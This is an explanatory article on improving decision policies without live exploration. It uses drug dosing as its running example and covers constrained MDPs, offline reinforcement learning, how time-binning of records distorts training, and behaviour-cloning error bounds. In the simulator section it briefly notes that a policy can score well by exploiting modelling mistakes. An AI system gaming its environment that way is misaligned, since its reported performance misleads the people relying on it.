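# Improving a policy when exploration is forbidden: imitation, offline reinforcement learning and verified constraints

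## What changes when a learning system may not explore

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. A program acts, observes the result, receives a numerical score, and adjusts how it acts to raise its total score. Researchers have applied it to board games, robots and the cooling of data centres. The program normally learns by trial and error, which is ruled out in settings such as intensive care units, motorways and chemical plants, because a trial that goes wrong there can kill someone.

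Drug dosing will serve as the running example. A patient has dangerously low blood pressure, and every hour a doctor sets the dose of a drug that raises it. The *state* is all the information the doctor can use at that hour: pressure, heart rate, lab values and the doses given so far. The *action* is the new dose. The *reward* is a number that scores what follows, for instance +100 if the patient leaves hospital alive, −100 if the patient dies, and 0 for every hour in between. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each possible action. It can be a simple instruction, such as "if the pressure is under the target, go up one step", or a neural network with a million parameters.

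The usual mathematical model for all this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $T(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so anything in the patient's history that still matters has to be part of the state. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 hours away counts for about 37% of its face value. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted total:

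$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

One more quantity matters throughout. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. Many of the algorithms that Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe rest on a simple recursion for it:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

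The value of a dose, or its Q-value, is the reward for this hour plus the discounted value of the patient's next state. With the true Q-values for the doctors' current policy, anyone could improve on that policy immediately by picking the dose with the highest Q-value in every state. But this requires finding out the Q-values of doses that the doctors do not give.

### Why a penalty does not replace the accident

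Exploration means taking actions with unknown consequences in order to learn from them. A common method, epsilon-greedy, picks the action that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. In a video game this loses the player a few lives, but on a hospital ward it means giving a patient a random dose.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) lists safe exploration as an AI safety problem. In its example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and a little prior knowledge is enough to tell which is safer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) had already sorted a sizeable literature into methods that change what the learner maximises and methods that change how it explores. The survey also gives the basic argument for why prior knowledge is necessary. A learner that explores at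 random has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad, so it can't avoid all bad states without knowledge from outside.

Even an enormous penalty may not stop a learning agent from causing accidents. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested penalties on Atari games, where they defined certain events as catastrophes, such as letting the paddle in Pong drift near the bottom of the screen. In two of the three games, they set the penalty well above the highest total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so that causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. A human overseer blocked every catastrophic action at first, after which only the penalty discouraged them. The agent then mostly avoided catastrophes, but the rate levelled off above zero. In Pong, this happened because the agent kept forgetting how bad a catastrophe was and had to cause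 one occasionally to relearn it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes the same cycle in deep Q-networks, which train on a rolling memory of past experience. Once accidents drop out of that memory, the Q-values stop discouraging the agent from repeating them.

A better memory might stop the learner from forgetting, but it would not prevent the first accident. A learner with no model of the world and no prior knowledge can discover that an outcome is penalized only by reaching that outcome or one much like it.

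The standard theory has the same gap. It typically guarantees that average regret, the shortfall per step against the best available policy, goes to zero over time. A program that kills one patient and then doses perfectly for a million hours can still meet that guarantee. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) require total regret to go to zero. They call this hopeless for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, because any untried action might be wonderful or disastrous, so they give the agent a mentor to ask. Even with a mentor, in the worst case an algorithm either keeps asking at a constant rate or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. The approach again relies on outside knowledge, and it works if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn and if that knowledge carries over, so that an action that is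 safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones.

### Three meanings of zero tolerance

"Zero tolerance" for accidents can mean any of three rules, and a method can satisfy one while violating the other two.

A ban on exploration may mean that nobody tries an untested action in order to learn. This restricts the learning process, and learning from old records satisfies it trivially. Wachi, Shen and Sui note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that offline algorithms are safe during training simply because nothing interacts with the environment. But a hospital can't infer from this how the finished policy will affect the first patient it is used on.

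They may mean that no violation ever happens, which makes the rule a hard constraint, a condition that must hold at every step. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) writes it as $c(x_k,u_k,w_k) \le 0$ for every time step $k$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action and $w$ the disturbance. This rule allows new actions if someone can show beforehand that they cannot lead to a violation. The proof has to look beyond the next state, because a car heading for a wall one metre away at 100 km/h has not hit it yet but can no longer stop in time. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) gives the general requirement that the policy must be able to stay safe indefinitely, so halting just before an unsafe state does not work. Such a proof requires prior knowledge. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), some work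 on zero violations assumes that the agent knows the exact constraint in advance. Other work assumes a fallback that satisfies the constraint with a known margin, together with a bound on how bad any single step can be.

Safety may also mean that the probability of a violation stays below a stated level. Brunke and colleagues apply this limit to each time step separately. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 independent steps is 63%. Wachi and colleagues also list the joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of any violation in the whole episode. A regulator who wants this constraint should specify it explicitly, and should expect to need a very large number of trials without a violation before believing that a system meets it.

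The literature calls all of these "safe". *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) gives an algorithm that achieves safety with probability one through a finite number of exposures to unsafe events. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present SOOPER, a strong recent method for learning on the live system. It starts with a cautious policy, tries new actions, and returns control to the cautious policy when the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come reaches a budget. They prove that, with high probability, every episode of learning respects the safety constraint. But the constraint limits *expected* cost, and the algorithm deliberately tries untested actions. That may be an excellent trade-off for a small robot, but a hospital that forbids experimental doses could not use the method, even with the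 proof.

### Limits on the average and limits on every case

The budget comes from the constrained Markov decision process, one of the most popular formal models in the field. It adds a cost function $c$ and a limit $d$ to the ordinary model:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

This formulation is popular because cost has the same mathematical form as reward. As Wachi and colleagues explain, an algorithm can therefore combine the two in a weighted sum and apply standard reinforcement learning methods. In effect, the constraint becomes a penalty whose size the algorithm adjusts. However, a learner that must estimate the cost by trial and error still has to experience accidents.

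The other problem is that the constraint limits only the average cost. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the cost is the hours a patient spends with dangerously low pressure, and the hospital accepts an average of half an hour. Under one policy, each of 100 patients spends 24 minutes in danger. Under another, 99 patients spend no time in danger, while one spends 40 hours there and dies. Both policies average 0.4 hours, so both satisfy the constraint. A hard constraint that no patient may spend more than an hour in danger would allow the first policy and reject the second.

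Optimisation can produce such a policy without anyone designing it. In a small test problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while going right stops both. If the limit on expected damage is 5, the optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. The average damage is then exactly 5, but about one episode in six causes 10 units or more, and about one in 38 causes 20 or more. With a hard limit of 5, the optimal policy goes left five times and then right in every episode, and earns the same average reward. García and Fernández had this kind of problem in mind when they complained that constrained criteria do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

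Designers can use a strict limit on the average number of unsafe steps per episode to limit the probability of entering an unsafe state, because that probability cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Holding the expected number to 0.001 therefore keeps the probability of an unsafe episode at or below one in a thousand. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result and adds that the average limit is sufficient but not necessary. The approach may therefore reject some acceptable policies, and it still allows a small probability of an unsafe episode.

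### The first use of a new policy is an experiment

Suppose the hospital allows no untested doses but has years of records. The way the doctors chose treatments in those records is the *behaviour policy*. A new policy can improve on it only by departing from it, but then some patient gets a treatment whose result nobody has observed, which makes that patient a test subject. Levine and colleagues describe the task as answering "what if" questions, because the policy's designers have to predict the results of a course of action that the data do not show.

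The records may already contain the variation that exploration would have produced, because doctors disagree with each other. If some patients in a given state got a low dose and others in much the same state got a high one, the hospital can compare the two doses without running a trial. A policy that always picks the better of the two only gives doses that similar patients have already received. *Coverage* is how well the recorded data include the states and actions that a new policy would produce.

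Coverage can even support a course of treatment that no patient has ever received. Suppose Dr A gets very good results in the first six hours and Dr B is good at weaning patients off the drug afterwards. A policy can copy A early and B late, since each step has a precedent in the data. Liu calls this trajectory stitching in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Applying B's results to A's patients relies on the Markov assumption, which here means that the state at hour six includes everything that matters to later outcomes. If A's treatment has a lasting effect that nobody charted, B's results may not apply, and the combined treatment is an experiment.

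How much a hospital can improve without experiments therefore depends on how much its doctors' treatment decisions varied, and no algorithm can add variation afterwards. If everyone on a ward follows the same protocol exactly, a learning system can learn almost nothing from the ward's records about how to improve on it.

Three families of methods work within these limits. One is *imitation*, which aims to do what the doctors would do in the same situation. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, supervised learning of a policy that copies the recorded actions. It needs no reward function, and any departure from current practice is a copying error. García and Fernández note that the quality of the demonstrations heavily limits the learner's performance, and that it is unclear how the learner should act in a state that no demonstration includes.

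*Offline reinforcement learning* has a more ambitious aim. It learns a reward-maximising policy from a fixed dataset, with no further interaction, by estimating which of the recorded ways of acting, or which combination of them, would have led to the best results. The danger is that the policy will choose actions it overrates. Liu explains that in ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy that overrates an action tries it, the result is bad, and the estimate comes down. Offline, there are no new data to correct the estimate, and maximisation favours the actions whose estimates are too high.

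With *run-time constraints*, a separate component checks each action before it takes effect and blocks or changes the dangerous ones, whichever policy is in charge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot helicopter with a hard-coded routine that overrides the learned policy and climbs whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. This works when the designers know every hazard in advance, which is less plausible for a power grid than for a helicopter. Brunke and colleagues stress that any guarantee depends on how accurate the assumptions about the system's behavior are. The component also does not help choose among the actions it permits.

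### What a simulator offers

A learning system can explore in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) adds that simulated experiments are repeatable and that modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel. Simulation played a key role in training drone-racing policies that beat human champions, and developers of self-driving cars also train in simulators.

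The difficulty returns through the simulator's errors. Aljalbout and colleagues state that no perfect simulator exists, and that a policy can score well in simulation just by exploiting modelling mistakes. For example, simulators rarely model batteries, but a real battery's voltage drops under load, so a real joint delivers less torque than the policy relies on. People are a worse problem, because simulators usually represent them as simple agents with preset movements, and Saunders and colleagues observe that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

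Engineers can write down most of the physics of a robot, but nobody has equations that good for a patient in septic shock, so a patient simulator has to rely heavily on hospital records. Where the records contain no example of a dose, the simulated response to it is a guess. The coverage problem therefore remains, and the first real patient is still a test subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* concludes that some exploration in the real world will probably always be necessary. Wendl and colleagues treat simulators more carefully than most. When SOOPER's cautious policy comes from a simulator, their theory requires a bound on the gap between the simulator and reality, which cannot be established from the simulator alone.

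## Turning records into a training set

Hospitals keep charts to treat patients and send bills, and factories keep logs to find faults. Neither kind of record comes divided into states, actions and rewards, so someone has to convert it before learning can start. Mistakes in the conversion are hard to notice later because the training and the usual tests both run on the converted data.

The training set is a table with one row per decision. Each row holds the state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ that followed and the next state $s'$.

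The state should contain everything the doctor knew when choosing the dose and nothing learned afterwards. If a nurse drew a blood sample at 09:00 and the lab reported it at 10:00, the result belongs in the state only from 10:00. Old readings are less informative than recent ones, so *medR* (2026), a method for designing clinical rewards, adds the time since the last observation to the state. Because a single reading can't show whether blood pressure is rising or falling, designers include several recent readings or train a network to compress the patient's history into a short list of numbers.

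The action is the treatment the patient actually received. If the doctor ordered 6 units and the nurse set the pump to 4, the action is 4. Designers often group doses into levels. More levels describe the treatment more precisely but leave fewer examples of each. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) uses five levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressor, a type of drug that raises blood pressure, for a total of 25 possible actions.

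The reward has to be computed from something in the log. Sun and Tang give 100 points for survival and nothing otherwise. Few people would dispute that score, but it gives no information about any single hour. Awarding points for each hour at the target pressure would give the learner more frequent feedback, but it might learn to produce good readings in patients who die anyway.

The last choice is the time step. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a complete example, for weaning patients off a mechanical heart pump. The pump logs 25 readings a second, and the training set keeps one value every ten minutes, or one for every 15,000 readings. A state is one hour of 12 measurements, the action is one of eight pump levels, and the reward follows a table drawn up with medical advice. Each choice is reasonable, but the ten-minute values may not show a crisis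 that lasts three minutes.

### The factor nobody wrote down

Suppose 200 patients have identical charts. The doctors can see at the bedside that half look strong and half look frail, but nobody writes this down. The high dose strains the heart and adds 10 percentage points to anyone's risk of death. The doctors suspect this, so they mostly give the high dose to strong patients.

| Patients | Deaths on high dose | Deaths on low dose |
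|---|---|---|
| Strong | 16 of 80 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Frail | 12 of 20 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All, as charted | 28 of 100 (28%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

A learner sees only the bottom row, where the high dose seems to save 14 patients in every 100, when in fact it kills 10. This is *confounding*: an unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome, and the learner attributes the factor's effect to the action. Confounding can also make a helpful action look harmful. Levine and colleagues mention that a naive program may conclude that any drug causes death, because healthy people don't get prescriptions.

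Data on two hundred million patients would give the same wrong answer with more confidence. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) identify exactly which details a record must keep for a single decision. For each patient history and action, divide the probability that the new policy chooses the action by the probability that the doctors chose it. If two histories have different ratios, they need different records, or the data can't determine the new policy's value. In the example, a policy of always giving the high dose has a ratio of 1/0.8 = 1.25 for strong patients and 1/0.2 = 5 for frail ones, so the chart has to record frailty. Weighting the deaths by these ratios then gives the correct mortality, (16 × 1.25 + 12 × 5)/200 = 40%, compared with 30% for always giving the low dose.

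The theorem also shows what a record can leave out. A blood marker may predict death very well, but if no doctor looked at it and the new policy ignores it too, the comparison is still valid without it. Data owners often remove variables for other reasons. Lee and colleagues describe a public release of Yahoo news-recommendation logs in which 1,193 user features were reduced to six.

The theorem assumes access to the full history. In a hospital, part of that history was known only to the doctor, and the best remedy is to ask doctors what they look at and start charting it. Logs from an automatic controller are much safer in this respect, because no hidden factor can have influenced the controller's choices if it acted only on logged inputs. The reward can also introduce confounding. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) found this in a stroke registry, where the score partly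 reflected how ill patients were to begin with.

### One patient, three training rows

The ordinary Markov decision process assumes regular time steps, but doctors act when something happens. The usual fix is *binning*, which cuts the record into equal periods and summarises each one. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that used offline reinforcement learning and found that 43 had resampled their data into regular intervals (*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*). In research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the standard interval is four hours. Sun and Tang trace this habit to the "AI Clinician", a dosing system that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018.

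Here is part of one patient's record, with a target pressure of at least 65.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:30 | Pressure 70, dose 2 |
| 09:10 | Pressure 50 |
| 09:15 | Doctor raises the dose from 2 to 6 |
| 09:40 | Pressure 74 |
| 10:30 | Pressure 76 |
| 11:00 | Doctor lowers the dose from 6 to 4 |

With one-hour bins, the average pressures are 70, 62 and 76. The average dose between 09:00 and 10:00 is 5, because the patient got 2 units for the first 15 minutes and 6 for the rest. An analyst can build the row for the doctor's 09:15 decision in several ways.

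| How the analyst builds the row | State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and action from the same hour | 62 | 5 | 76 |
| State from the hour before the action | 70 | 5 | 62 |
| State at the moment of the decision | 50 | 6 | 76, after 105 minutes |

The first row is misaligned. Its state of 62 averages the 50 that alarmed the doctor and the 74 that the drug produced, so it contains the result of the action it is supposed to explain. Researchers call this look-ahead bias. A policy trained on such rows can't be given the same kind of state at the bedside, because the second half of the hour hasn't happened yet.

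Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo examined this kind of misalignment in *Off by a Beat*. The recommended repair is to take the state from the window just before the action's window, as Sun and Tang do, and also Frost and colleagues. This removes the look-ahead but can introduce another error. In the second row, the pressure was a comfortable 70, the doctor more than doubled the dose, and the pressure fell to 62. A learner would conclude that the drug lowers blood pressure, because the reading of 50 that made the doctor act is counted as part of the result.

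Only the third row has the events in the right order. Fifteen-minute bins would also have kept the order by separating the reading from the dose change, but most bins would then have no reading, and the analyst would have to guess the missing values.

This reversal is common in real records. Frost and colleagues studied 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records from Massachusetts. They looked for cases where a nurse or doctor raised the insulin after a high glucose reading, or cut it after a low one. The median delay after a high reading was 14 minutes. Even with the recommended alignment, binning reversed cause and effect in over 70% of the pairs, and longer bins made it worse. This is because two events 14 minutes apart land in the same one-hour bin about 77% of the time and in the same four-hour bin about 94% of the time. Averaging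 also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose, and merged separate insulin decisions into one.

*Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam and Saria, 2018) explains the problem as a form of confounding. The doctor reacted to particular values at particular times. Binning deletes this information, so it becomes an unrecorded confounder even though the original records contained it. In the paper's simulation of a spring that receives occasional pushes, pushes were more likely when recent readings were low. Models fitted to the original data estimated the effect of a push correctly, but models fitted to data in bins 20 or 25 steps wide got the sign of the effect wrong. When the pushes didn't depend on the readings, all the models were accurate.

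### What binning did to the policies

A wrong sign in a fitted model might still do little harm to a policy, so Frost and colleagues trained policies on different versions of the same data and tested them in two simulated environments.

One environment is LavaGap, a small grid in which a program has to reach a green square without touching lava, with only part of the grid visible. It scores 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for hitting lava or running out of its 100 steps. The other is the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. The program sets an insulin infusion for up to 48 hours and receives the patient's glucose, the current infusion rate, the time of day and any carbohydrates eaten. The experiment used 30 virtual patients, 18 for training and six for the final test.

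The researchers made the timing irregular in both simulators. A LavaGap decision lasted one or three steps, and an insulin rate lasted between ten minutes and two hours, at random. In each simulator, a program trained there by trial and error stood in for the clinician. To leave room for improvement, the researchers chose a version that performed at 70–80% of the program's best level, and recorded what it did.

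The *unprocessed* data kept every decision with its true duration. In the *interpolated* data, each time step counted as a separate decision, so an insulin rate held for an hour became six ten-minute decisions. The *binned* data averaged glucose and insulin over two or four hours or, in LavaGap, kept every second step. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), the study's preprint, shows how binning can reverse the order of events. A virtual patient eats, and the program then raises the insulin sharply to counter the coming rise in glucose, but in the binned data the insulin rises before the meal. A learner can't learn from such data that the meal prompted the insulin.

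The researchers trained policies with behaviour cloning and two offline algorithms, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, both of which keep the policy close to actions in the data. They repeated each training run 50 times. On the unprocessed diabetes data, the two offline algorithms clearly beat the stand-in clinician. Every policy trained on four-hour bins did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than the policies trained on unprocessed data. Two-hour bins did less damage but never produced an improvement. When behaviour cloning was trained on binned data, almost every episode ended early because glucose reached an extreme level. In LavaGap, only unprocessed data produced policies better than the one that generated the data.

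Interpolated data contain no false averages, but in the diabetes task they helped only implicit Q-learning, and only modestly. Frost and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on them learns doses suited to correction every ten minutes, which are too strong or too weak when the next decision is two hours away. Having these policies make decisions every ten minutes did not fix the problem. A two-hour infusion then takes twelve decisions, and each is another chance to drift into states that the data don't cover.

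Most worryingly, binned data distorted the test that researchers would normally run before a trial. Frost and colleagues used this test, fitted Q-evaluation, to estimate policies' scores from records alone. The estimates were fairly accurate for policies trained on unprocessed or interpolated data. For policies trained on binned data, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times the baseline score, but the policies actually matched the baseline or fell below it. The evaluation used the same binned data as the training, so it reproduced the policies' errors about the patient.

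These losses may differ in size in a hospital. The simulated patient has few measurements, so averaging destroys a larger share of the information than it would for a real patient. The gaps between decisions are also random in the simulation, whereas a real doctor returns sooner to a worrying patient. The length of the gap is then a clue to the patient's condition, and binning would remove that clue too.

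### Shorter steps or real decision times

If four-hour bins are too coarse, the obvious remedy is to shorten them. Sun and Tang compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on 18,377 intensive care stays of patients with sepsis. They used the same patients and training procedure for each, and scaled the fluid levels to the step length. They also tested each policy on data divided into steps of each length, since a policy could otherwise score well just because its test was easier.

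Steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable results overall when the algorithm used a fixed estimate of how the doctors behaved. The pattern changed when a neural network learned that estimate during training. The differences were small. With the fixed estimate, the selected policies' main scores ranged from about 91 to 98 out of 100, while the doctors scored 94.

This is weak evidence that step size hardly matters, because every score came from binned records, the kind of test that misled Frost and colleagues. Short steps also make the test less reliable. A policy that makes more decisions has more chances to differ from the doctors, so fewer patients received the treatment it would have given. The test set held about 2,750 stays, but the estimate for the one-hour policy on one-hour data was about as reliable as one from 48 patients. The estimate for the eight-hour policy on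 eight-hour data was about as reliable as one from 306.

A *semi-Markov decision process* avoids the choice by allowing each action to last for a different time. Each row gets one more entry, the time $\Delta t$ until the next decision. The learner then adjusts $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\max_{a'}Q(s',a'), \qquad r=\sum_{i=0}^{\Delta t-1}\gamma^{i}p_{i+1}$$

where $p_{i+1}$ is the reward in each small time unit while the action lasts. The only changes to the ordinary method are that $r$ adds up everything earned during the interval and that the discount depends on how long the interval was.

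Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, applied this to warfarin, a blood thinner. Their data covered 28,444 patients, with clinic visits one day to three months apart. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, a value 90 days away should count for about 40%, but an algorithm that treats every visit as one step would count it at 99%. The researchers also tried adding rows so that every day had one. The resulting policy tended to leave the dose unchanged, since most of the rows were added for days on which nobody had made a decision. The semi-Markov version of the same algorithm changed doses in much the same directions as the clinicians, which makes its policy more believable but doesn't show that patients would do better under it.

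The method still needs the reward between visits. Fatemi and colleagues assumed that the clotting measure changed linearly between visits, and used the interpolated values only to compute the reward, never as states. The method also needs the times of decisions, which can be harder to obtain. If a log records only dose changes, it has no row for a doctor who examined the patient and decided to change nothing. *Insulin4RL* (2026), a dataset on insulin in intensive care, stores the number of minutes until the next decision, so researchers don't have to reconstruct the timing.

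### Checks before training

A short program can test the time order of every row. Every reading in the state must come before the action, and every reading in the next state must come after it. The first row in the worked example fails because its state includes the 09:40 reading. The second fails because its next state includes the 09:10 reading, taken five minutes before the doctor touched the pump.

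The next step is to count how many patients received each action in each kind of state. The data can include enough patients for single decisions but far too few for a course of treatment. With 25 actions, three consecutive decisions have 15,625 possible combinations, nearly as many as there are stays in Sun and Tang's data.

Statisticians also test for confounding by checking covariate balance. They give more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unlikely for them, then check whether the treatment groups look alike. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied this test to the standard sepsis set-up, which has up to 18 steps. On held-out patients, the weighting improved the balance for only about the first two steps. The paper concludes that either the sepsis studies are at high risk of bias or the test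 is too noisy for such long treatments. Even passing the test would not have ruled out confounding, because in the example of the 200 patients, both dose groups look identical in the records and the high dose still kills people.

Finally, someone should compare the number of deaths and dangerous readings in the raw log with the number in the training set. Averaging can hide dangerous readings, as it did when it turned a pressure of 50 into 62. Rules about which patients to include can remove deaths. Sun and Tang kept only stays with at least eight hours of data so that they could compare step sizes fairly, but such a rule excludes anyone who dies in the fifth hour. Patients who moved to another hospital should also be checked, because it is easy to code a missing death certificate as survival. If the raw log contains no bad outcomes, processing can't show a learner where the danger starts.

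## Imitation as a starting policy

The simplest use of a training set is to copy the people who produced it. Behaviour cloning takes the state and action from each row, ignores the reward and the next state, and fits a model that predicts the action from the state. The usual measure of fit is the logarithmic loss. With $n$ recorded patients and $T$ decisions for each, the learner picks the policy

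$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies the model can represent. If the doctor gave 6 units and the model had assigned that dose a probability of 0.8, the row adds 0.22 to the loss. A probability of 0.01 would add 4.6. Standard software can do the fitting. When the action is a number instead of one of a few levels, designers often minimise the squared difference between the two doses.

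Cloning is the usual first step because it needs neither exploration nor a reward function. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that in many fields it is easier to demonstrate good behaviour than to write a reward that produces it. A clone also stays close to known practice. A perfect copy of the doctors would be exactly as safe as they are, and no one can guarantee that a policy that tries to outperform them would be at least as safe.

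### How small errors add up

In practice, clones make errors, and Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the harm can grow with the square of the task's length. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average share of decisions on which the clone differs from the expert, measured in the states the expert visits. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for every hour that the patient's pressure is dangerously low, and let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$.

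Until its first different decision, the clone does exactly what the expert would have done, so it passes through the same states. The chance that it departs at all in $T$ steps is therefore at most the sum of the error rates at each step, which is $T\varepsilon$. After that it may be in states that the records don't contain. In the worst case it then gets everything wrong, at a cost of at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives

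$$C(\hat\pi)-C(\pi^*)\ \le\ T\varepsilon\times T=\varepsilon T^2$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the clone costs at most 10 extra hours of a possible 100. It reaches 10 only if all its errors fall on the first step and it never recovers. If the errors fall evenly and independently, a clone that never recovers loses about 5 hours.

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ the bound is 100, which is already the maximum, so it rules nothing out. Yet this clone agrees with the doctors 99% of the time, which would please most people who train classifiers. If its errors were evenly spread and it never recovered from one, it would lose about 37 hours.

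The problem also appears in experiments. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a policy to copy a human player's steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The kart kept falling off the track, and adding more laps of human driving did not help, because the laps were all similar and contained few recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy trained to copy it got stuck when it ended up right against one. Similarly, the records of a ward whose doctors always treat falling blood pressure early lack examples of late treatment.

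### DAgger, and why a hospital can use only part of it

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects the expert's answers in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Record the expert and train a first clone.
2. Let the clone act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new clone.
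5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the clone that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can make a random share of the decisions, so that a poor first clone doesn't fill the data with states that a better clone would never reach.

The error rate $\varepsilon$ is now measured on the clone's own states. Compare a run in which the clone makes the first 10 decisions and the expert finishes with one in which the clone makes the first 11. The two runs differ in who makes the 11th decision. If a mistake there adds at most $u$ to the loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the average difference is at most $u$ times the error rate at that step. A run by the expert alone and a run by the clone alone are separated by $T$ such changes, so the total extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u=2$ hours, the clone with $\varepsilon=0.01$ loses at most 2 hours instead of a possible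 100. In the kart game, after 15 training rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track.

The improvement depends on $u$ being small, which means that the expert can quickly correct the clone's mistakes. If one wrong dose can kill, $u$ is as large as the number of hours remaining, and the bound returns to order $\varepsilon T^2$.

Step 2 is the larger obstacle, because it lets a half-trained policy treat patients. If the doctor instead decides every dose and the clone only displays a suggestion, the patients pass through the doctor's states, and the new rows add little to the hospital's existing records. As a compromise, the doctor could accept suitable suggestions and override the rest. This reaches some of the clone's states, but none that follow only from a dose the doctor would override. Doctors could also label charts from a simulator, provided the simulator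 correctly predicts the effects of the unusual doses that led to those charts.

### When a longer task does no extra harm

The $\varepsilon T^2$ bound is correct, but Foster and colleagues showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss often does much better. If the expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

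where $J$ is the expected total reward, $R$ is the largest possible total and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. The length of the task does not appear. Suppose the chart sorts patients into 50 states and there are five dose levels, which makes $5^{50}$ possible policies. If the reward is 1 for survival and the hospital has 10,000 records, then with 95% confidence the clone's survival rate is at most 6.7 percentage points below the doctors'. It makes no difference whether a stay lasts ten hours or a thousand.

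The proof also starts from the chance that the clone ever departs from the expert. The older argument bounds that chance by adding up $T$ separate error rates. But the logarithmic losses for one patient add up to the negative log-probability of that patient's full sequence of doses, so minimising them fits whole courses of treatment, and a longer course gives more evidence about the same policy.

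Several conditions apply:

- The model must be able to represent the expert's actual policy. A ward may fail this, because its doctors use information that the chart lacks.
- The same parameters must serve at every step. A separate model for each hour brings back a factor of $T$.
- The total reward must have a fixed limit. If every hour earns up to 1, then $R=T$ and the loss can grow in proportion to $T$.
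- If the expert sometimes chooses differently in the same state, the error generally shrinks only with $\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times the records. The penalty is smaller when the different choices lead to similar results.

If the expert is deterministic and the first two conditions hold, no method that queries the expert, including DAgger, can do better in general. Querying the expert may still help when the model cannot represent the expert's policy.

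The proof also suggests a check, which is to replay the records of patients left out of training and measure the share for whom the clone's dose differs from the doctor's at least once. The clone's expected loss is at most $R$ times that share. If the share is 8%, survival can fall by at most about 8 percentage points, allowing for sampling error and assuming future patients are similar. Accuracy per decision, the usual measure, looks much better than this share. A clone that matches the doctor on 99% of decisions, with independent errors, differs at least once for 63% of patients who need 100 decisions. The check is uninformative on a ward where doctors often disagree, because almost every patient will show a difference.

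### Doses on a continuous scale

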